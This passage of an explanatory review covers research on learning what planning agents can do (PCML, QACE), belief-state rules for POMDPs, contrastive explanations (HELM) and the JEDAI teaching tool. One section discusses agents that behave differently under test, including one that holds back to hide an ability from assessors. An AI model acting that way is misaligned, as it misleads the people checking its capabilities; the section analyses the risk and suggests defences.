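| MiniGrid, a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava | GPT-4.1-mini | about 60% less error than random testing |
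| SayCan, a robot handling blocks on a table | Llama 3.1 8B choosing among ready-made skills | about 20% less error |
| Overcooked, a kitchen game | trained by reinforcement learning | 60% less error |
| Blocksworld, stacking blocks with chance outcomes | LAO*, a conventional planner | random testing needed 19 times as many capability executions to match it |

The improvement was smaller for SayCan because the agent's erratic behaviour made each test less informative. An agent that used a vision-language model to stack blocks from pictures was similarly erratic. With this agent, PCML gained an early lead and then levelled off.

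The learned models showed behavior that someone who had seen one successful demonstration could hardly have guessed. The MiniGrid agent reached the northwest part of the grid only 10% of the time, and it tended to pick up a key and open a door that it didn't need. It fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the northwest, but failed when it started near the key. The SayCan agent put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%. When the two blocks were close together, its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one.

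These language models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The odd pattern of the failures is a better argument for PCML, since a user would not think to check whether being closer to a key makes it harder to pick up.

The pattern also limits how far a learned model applies. In an earlier version, the researchers tried to turn their results into general rules, as AIA does, but the rules predicted badly. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some parts of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way. PCML therefore learns about particular objects in a particular place, and a user who moved house might have to start again. Learning was limited to two days in most environments.

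LAO* always placed block A on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on block B. It could have used B even when C was clear, but its tie-breaking favored C. Bramblett and colleagues acknowledge that PCML can't yet reliably distinguish what an agent can't do from what it can do but doesn't. The difference matters to a user who relies on a robot never entering the nursery.

The error figures also leave out information that a cautious user would want. To focus on what the agents could achieve, the researchers removed capabilities that the agent never achieved, and conditions under which a capability always failed, before measuring error. But a request that always fails can still break something. Random testing is also a fairly weak baseline, and a model with 60% less error than random testing may still be inaccurate.

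### What the guarantees cover

PCML assumes that the assessor can see the whole environment, that the simulator can return to earlier states, and that someone has supplied an abstraction to translate the simulator's states into the user's predicates. In the experiments, each intent was a single literal, meaning a statement that should become true or false, such as "the green block is on the yellow block". A request to clean the kitchen and leave the cat alone would need at least two literals.

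Other researchers have begun to relax the first of these assumptions for simpler models of actions. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns such models from image sequences in which some images are missing or don't fully show the state of the world. In six visual planning domains, the method recovered relevant parts of the true model. It learns from existing records, so unlike PCML, it doesn't choose tests.

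Bramblett and colleagues prove that PCML's pessimistic model is sound (every change it allows appears in the data) and complete (it allows every change in the data). The main text calls the optimistic model sound, but the proof in the appendix shows that it is complete. For QACE, the same terms compare the model with the agent itself, which is a stronger claim and depends on having adequate predicates. In both cases, a model can be sound and complete even if the agent it describes is unsafe.

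If PCML's two models come to agree and the tests have revealed every possible outcome, the models match the agent's true model. A user can't easily know whether the tests have revealed every outcome. An outcome that occurs in 1% of runs has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs, and both models would then leave it out. PCML stops after 20 queries in a row that reveal nothing new, and it is designed to look for unfamiliar situations more than to repeat familiar ones, so it is weakest at finding rare accidents during routine jobs. To be 95% confident that an accident has less than a 1% chance per run, a user would need about 300 runs of the same job without one.

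Users need more confidence in an agent for some tasks than for others. Daniel Bramblett, the doctoral student who led the PCML paper, told The State Press in February 2026 that the lab is also studying how confident users must be when they assign tasks to agents.

### Putting a learned model into words

Few householders will want to read PDDL. In the Zelda study, the researchers used fixed templates to turn each predicate into English. A language model could write more natural English, but it might change the meaning.

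The lab also built a benchmark called AutoEval to test this kind of translation (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*). AutoEval generates random logical formulas. A language model translates each formula into English and then, without seeing the original, translates the English back into logic. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. A model could pass by making two errors that cancel out, but this should be rare.

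The researchers tested 17 language models. For logical expressions with more than 20 operators (words such as "and", "or" and "not"), none preserved the meaning more than half the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason before they answer, also had trouble in a smaller test. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The method remains useful because AutoEval can generate new formulas for each new model. Someone who used a language model to explain a robot's abilities could check the explanation the same way, by translating it back and comparing it with the original.

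### Agents that behave differently under test

All these methods assume that an agent will behave in use as it did in the tests. An agent that behaved differently under test could mislead the assessor, however well the assessor chose its queries.

The papers on iCaML, QACE and PCML don't discuss this possibility, so any estimate of the risk must be inferred from how the methods work. The risk seems small for a conventional planner like LAO*, which runs the same search in a test as in use. It is larger for an agent that runs on a language model, because the wording of a request can affect what the agent does, and PCML's predicates describe only the environment. PCML's error figures wouldn't show the problem either, because they come from additional runs in the same simulator.

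An agent that held back during testing would seem less capable than it is. The pessimistic model would leave out the hidden ability, and a parent might conclude that the robot can't open the medicine cabinet. Testers could reduce this risk by varying how they word each request and adding predicates for the wording, so that PCML could learn whether wording affects what the agent does. Users could also keep a record of real jobs and compare it with the model's predictions. If the model gives the robot an 80% chance of fetching a key and the robot fails ten times out of twelve, either the model or the simulator is wrong. But this works only for behaviour that occurs often, and users might not discover a rare, harmful action until it had already caused harm.

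## Telling an agent what to do and understanding its plans

A user who knows what an agent can do still has to tell it how to behave. This is harder when the agent can't see everything that matters, because users' wishes are usually about the real state of the world and the agent may have only noisy evidence of it.

### Preferences when the agent is unsure

Planning researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces its old belief b with a new one:

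b′(s′) = α Ω(s′,a,o) Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s)

Here T(s,a,s′) is the chance that the action leads from state s to state s′, and Ω(s′,a,o) is the chance of observing o in s′. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Choosing the best actions from a belief state is very hard in general. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

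Stating preferences is difficult too. Designers usually express them as a reward function, which takes a lot of trial and error and can produce unintended behaviour even when experts write it for a simple task. Rewarding an agent for what it believes is even riskier, because it may try to form the belief without achieving the result.

In *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, Bramblett and Srivastava (2024) let the user write rules about the belief state instead. In their example, a robot on a spaceship has lost contact with the ship, and either could be broken. Every repair risks causing new faults, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot. The user therefore writes that the robot should repair itself if it is probably broken. If not, it should repair the ship if the ship is probably broken, and otherwise wait for more evidence.

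Each condition is a belief-state query, which compares the probability of some statement with a threshold. The user decides the order of the rules, and the agent chooses the thresholds for "probably". It looks for thresholds that minimise the expected cost, roughly the average number of steps needed to reach the goal.

Srivastava had used such queries before, in a technical report with Xiang Cheng, Stuart Russell and Avi Pfeffer on "open-universe" planning, in which the agent doesn't know in advance which objects exist. He and his coauthors tried thresholds at random, and Bramblett and Srivastava later showed how to search for the best ones.

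### Why only some thresholds matter

A threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, but many thresholds lead to the same behaviour, so they don't all need to be tried. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that it is broken, and its fault sensor is right 60% of the time. One fault reading raises the belief to 0.60, a second raises it to 0.69 and a third to 0.77. Thresholds of 0.62 and 0.68 therefore lead to the same behaviour, since both require two fault readings.

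A reading of "no fault" cancels a fault reading, so after at most three readings the belief can have only seven values (0.23, 0.31, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77). These values divide the possible thresholds into eight groups, and all the thresholds in a group have the same effect on the robot.

Bramblett and Srivastava prove that this holds in general. If the number of steps is limited, the possible combinations of thresholds fall into finitely many regions, and the expected cost is constant within each region (it is "piecewise constant"). The number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, and good regions can be far apart, so the search is not easy. Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, works as follows.

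1. It starts with a single region that contains every allowed combination of thresholds.
2. It selects a region, usually one with a low estimated cost, and picks thresholds at random from within it.
3. It simulates the agent with those thresholds and records the cost.
4. It works out which other thresholds could have led to the same sequence of rules and observations, and splits the region into those that could and those that couldn't.
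5. It repeats this until time runs out, then returns the region with the lowest estimated cost.

The chance that it finds the best region approaches 100% as the number of simulations grows without limit.

### What the rules cost and what they guarantee

The researchers tested the algorithm on a version of the spaceship problem and three other problems. In one, a self-driving car has to change lanes without knowing exactly where another car is. Its rules are to change lanes if this is probably safe, to slow down if the other car is probably close, and otherwise to keep going.

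On the spaceship problem, the chosen thresholds gave an expected cost about 16% lower than random ones. On the other three problems, random thresholds more than tripled the cost. Two standard optimisation methods did worse than Partition Refinement Search on cost, but on the spaceship problem they reached the goal 18% more often. A user who mainly wants the fault fixed might prefer their thresholds. The paper's formula for expected cost may contribute to this conflict, because a run that never reaches the goal adds nothing to the sum. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the step limit as the highest possible cost, which suggests that failed runs do count.)

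The researchers also ran DESPOT, a general POMDP planner that ignores the user's rules. It reduced the expected cost by 20% on a variant of the spaceship problem and by 13% on a problem where a robot visits a bank and a shop. But its behaviour fitted the user's rules in only 7.3% of spaceship runs and in none of the shopping runs. On a harder problem, where a rover collects rock samples, DESPOT reached the goal only 0.5% of the time, so the rules can help an agent find a workable plan.

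Bramblett and Srivastava call the resulting behaviour "user-aligned", but they guarantee only that it fits the rules for *some* choice of thresholds. In a spaceship problem with a limit of 12 steps, the expected cost was lowest in two regions, one with a robot threshold of at most 0.16 and the other with a ship threshold of at most 0.1. With so little time, the best strategy was to choose a repair station and go there whatever the sensors showed. But few users would call something "probably" broken if it had a 17% chance of being broken. Because the algorithm starts from a specified range of thresholds, someone could prevent this by allowing only those above 0.5, but the user would have to know to ask for it.

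Someone also has to write the rules in formal notation and supply the sensor's error rates. Bramblett and Srivastava leave it to future work to develop methods that would help users express their requirements.

### Answering "why not do it my way?"

Even an agent that follows its instructions can puzzle its user. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to its base before going to collect a rock. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation, because it has to show why the rover didn't follow the plan the operator expected.

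The rover could answer with its complete technical model, but most of that, such as the details of its storage compartments, would be irrelevant. Sreedharan and colleagues' method, HELM, looks for the least detail that refutes the user's plan. It removes predicates from the agent's model to create simpler versions, each of which might match what the user knows. It keeps the versions in which the user's plan would work, since the user evidently thinks it would. It then looks for the smallest set of predicates that makes the plan fail when added back. In the rover's case, this is a single predicate, so the rover only has to explain that collecting a rock requires a battery that is more than 75% charged.

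The user's question also gives clues about their expertise. An engineer might ask why the rover doesn't charge from its solar panels and then go straight to the rock. The engineer already knows about the battery, so HELM would look for a different fact, perhaps about the panels.

A user may suggest several plans at once. Finding the explanation that refutes them all with the fewest changes to the user's picture of the agent's actions is NP-complete, so it can take very long in large cases. HELM's faster method repeatedly adds the predicate that requires the fewest changes per plan refuted. On rover problems with four suggested plans, this method took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204 for an exhaustive search, and its explanations required only 5% more changes. They involved about 11 changes each, while explaining every missing predicate would have involved 193.

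The researchers also demonstrated the idea on a real robot that puts away groceries. The robot asks a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. If a novice asks why the robot doesn't do this itself, the explanation is that it can't reach. If an expert suggests gripping the jar near the bottom, the explanation is that the gripper would hit the table.

HELM was first designed for users whose knowledge was incomplete but not wrong. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, extended it to users with false beliefs. With such users, the system can't infer from a question what the user knows, so it has to consider every predicate in its model.

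They also tested whether less detailed explanations help, using a puzzle game in which 28 students had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they tried something impossible, half the students got an explanation with every detail of the game's rules and half got a simplified one. The group with simplified explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 compared with 10.1 on a 20-point scale). The groups were small, and the researchers simplified explanations by picking a failed precondition at random instead of searching for the best one. The results therefore support leaving out detail, but not HELM's way of choosing what to leave out.

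A contrastive explanation also has a narrow purpose, since it can show that the user's plan would fail without showing that the agent's own plan is good. Some users may be unable to follow the reasoning even when they have all the facts, a problem the same researchers address in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*.

### Teaching beginners with JEDAI

The lab put these explanations into *JEDAI* (Shah, Verma and colleagues, 2021), a teaching tool designed for people with no background in AI. A user builds a plan by dragging blocks such as "pick up the plank with the left gripper" into a sequence. If the plan won't work, JEDAI uses HELM to explain one of the errors. If the plan works, a planner converts it into arm movements, and the user watches a simulated robot carry them out.

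A later version, JEDAI.Ed, checks the plan each time the user adds a block. Other software works out the explanations, and a language model can then put them into plain English. JEDAI.Ed also adapts its exercises to the student, as Srivastava's principle P2 recommends. An action's score goes up by one when the student uses it correctly without a hint, and down by one otherwise. The next exercise concentrates on actions with low scores.

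In *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots*, Karia, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions in a study of 42 university students with little or no background in computer science. Half the students used each version. After 12 minutes of training, all the students had another 12 minutes to make a robot deliver several cans, a task that took at least 16 instructions.

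JEDAI.Ed users solved the task in 235 seconds on average, 20% faster than JEDAI users. Four JEDAI.Ed users failed to solve it, as did three JEDAI users. About 86% of JEDAI.Ed users found the explanations helpful, and 90% said they understood the robot's abilities and limits better. The researchers then gave 19 more students a version of JEDAI.Ed with random exercises instead of adapted ones, and these students took about as long as the JEDAI users. The time saved probably came from the adapted exercises rather than better explanations.

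Both versions explain errors, so comparing them can't establish how much explanations help. The study relied on students' opinions of how well they understood the robot. Having them predict which new tasks the robot would fail would be a stronger test. The team also took JEDAI.Ed to two high schools, where most of about 90 students completed their tasks without supervision, although network delays disrupted the video of the robot.

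### When a sensible plan is physically impossible

JEDAI users can write "pick up the can" without specifying the angle of every joint in the robot's arm. Abstractions like this give people and planners a shared vocabulary, but a plan that makes sense in those terms may be impossible to carry out.

Suppose a robot has to move block 1 to another part of a table. According to a simple description, the robot can pick up any block if its gripper is empty, so the plan is to pick up block 1 and put it down in the new place. But the gripper can't reach block 1 without hitting block 2.

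Listing every possible obstruction in advance is impractical. Even a flat world with five objects and ten sampled points along each axis would require computing almost 50,000 facts for the starting position alone. For one arm and the base of a real robot, the number would be about 100 billion. In *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, including Russell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, found a way to discover only the obstructions that matter.

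1. The task planner, which works with abstract actions, assumes that nothing is in the way. It plans to pick up block 1 from "a grasping pose for block 1", without giving any coordinates.
2. A program called the interface layer tries actual coordinates for that pose, and a motion planner looks for a path to each one that avoids collisions. It finds none.
3. The interface layer picks one of the failed attempts, identifies the obstacle and adds a new fact to the task planner's description: block 2 obstructs block 1.
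4. The task planner makes a new plan, which is to move block 2 first and then pick up block 1.

If the robot can't move the obstacle, as with the table, the task planner may find no solution. The interface layer then tries a different pose. The method works with ordinary task and motion planners, and the researchers used it to have a robot lay a dinner table and retrieve objects from a crowded table. It requires that the reason for a failure can be expressed as a predicate. Shah and others later extended this kind of planning to actions with uncertain results, using an "anytime" method that produces a usable policy early and covers more possible outcomes the longer it runs.

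### When abstract descriptions mislead

In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) examined why simplified descriptions go wrong. Planning researchers have long used a "blocks world" in which a robot can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it. They pointed out that this description would be accurate only for an unusual robot, such as one that hangs from an infinitely high ceiling and lifts blocks by suction or magnetism.

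Leaving out a predicate can make a description misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose a description doesn't record whether the robot is holding a block. The action "place the block on the shelf" will then sometimes move the block and sometimes do nothing, depending on whether the robot picked it up earlier. A planner using this description would find no plan that is sure to move the block, even though picking it up and then placing it always works. Srivastava and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise if the description keeps every predicate that appears in an action's preconditions.

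Other missing details are under the robot's control. If the description leaves out which side the gripper approaches from, the gripper may end up on the left or the right of the block. A planner would normally treat the side as chance and find no reliable way to get the gripper to the left, even though the robot can choose to approach from there. The paper recommends marking such outcomes as the agent's choice, which researchers call "angelic nondeterminism".

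HELM simplifies its models by removing preconditions, so plans that would fail in reality can succeed in the simplified models. This is harmless when the system is explaining something, because it still has the full model. But a user who had only the simplified model to decide what to ask of a robot could easily make a bad plan.

### Learning abstractions instead of writing them

Good abstractions can also let an agent reuse what it has worked out. Srivastava's doctoral thesis was about plans with loops, such as "while there is a crate in the truck, unload it", which can handle any number of objects. Rushang Karia has studied policies that depend on the relations between objects, which let an agent apply what it learns on small problems to larger ones. Rashmeet Nayyar has worked on reinforcement learning agents that form their own abstractions, treating different states as the same when the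 differences don't matter for the task.

In most of the work on explanations and robot planning described above, people wrote the abstractions by hand. Shah and colleagues wanted JEDAI to learn them, and Naman Shah has since worked on this problem more generally. *From Real World to Logic and Back* (2024) describes robots that invent their own predicates, actions and planning models from raw data, and use them to plan long tasks. Other groups are working on similar problems, as in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026).

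Learned abstractions could save experts a lot of work and might include physical details that a person would forget. But users may not recognise the predicates, which is also a problem with passive learners that create their own. A robot might learn to distinguish two groups of arm positions because grasps usually succeed from one and fail from the other. Someone would have to work out what that distinction meant and name it before a user could write a rule about it or understand an explanation that mentioned it.
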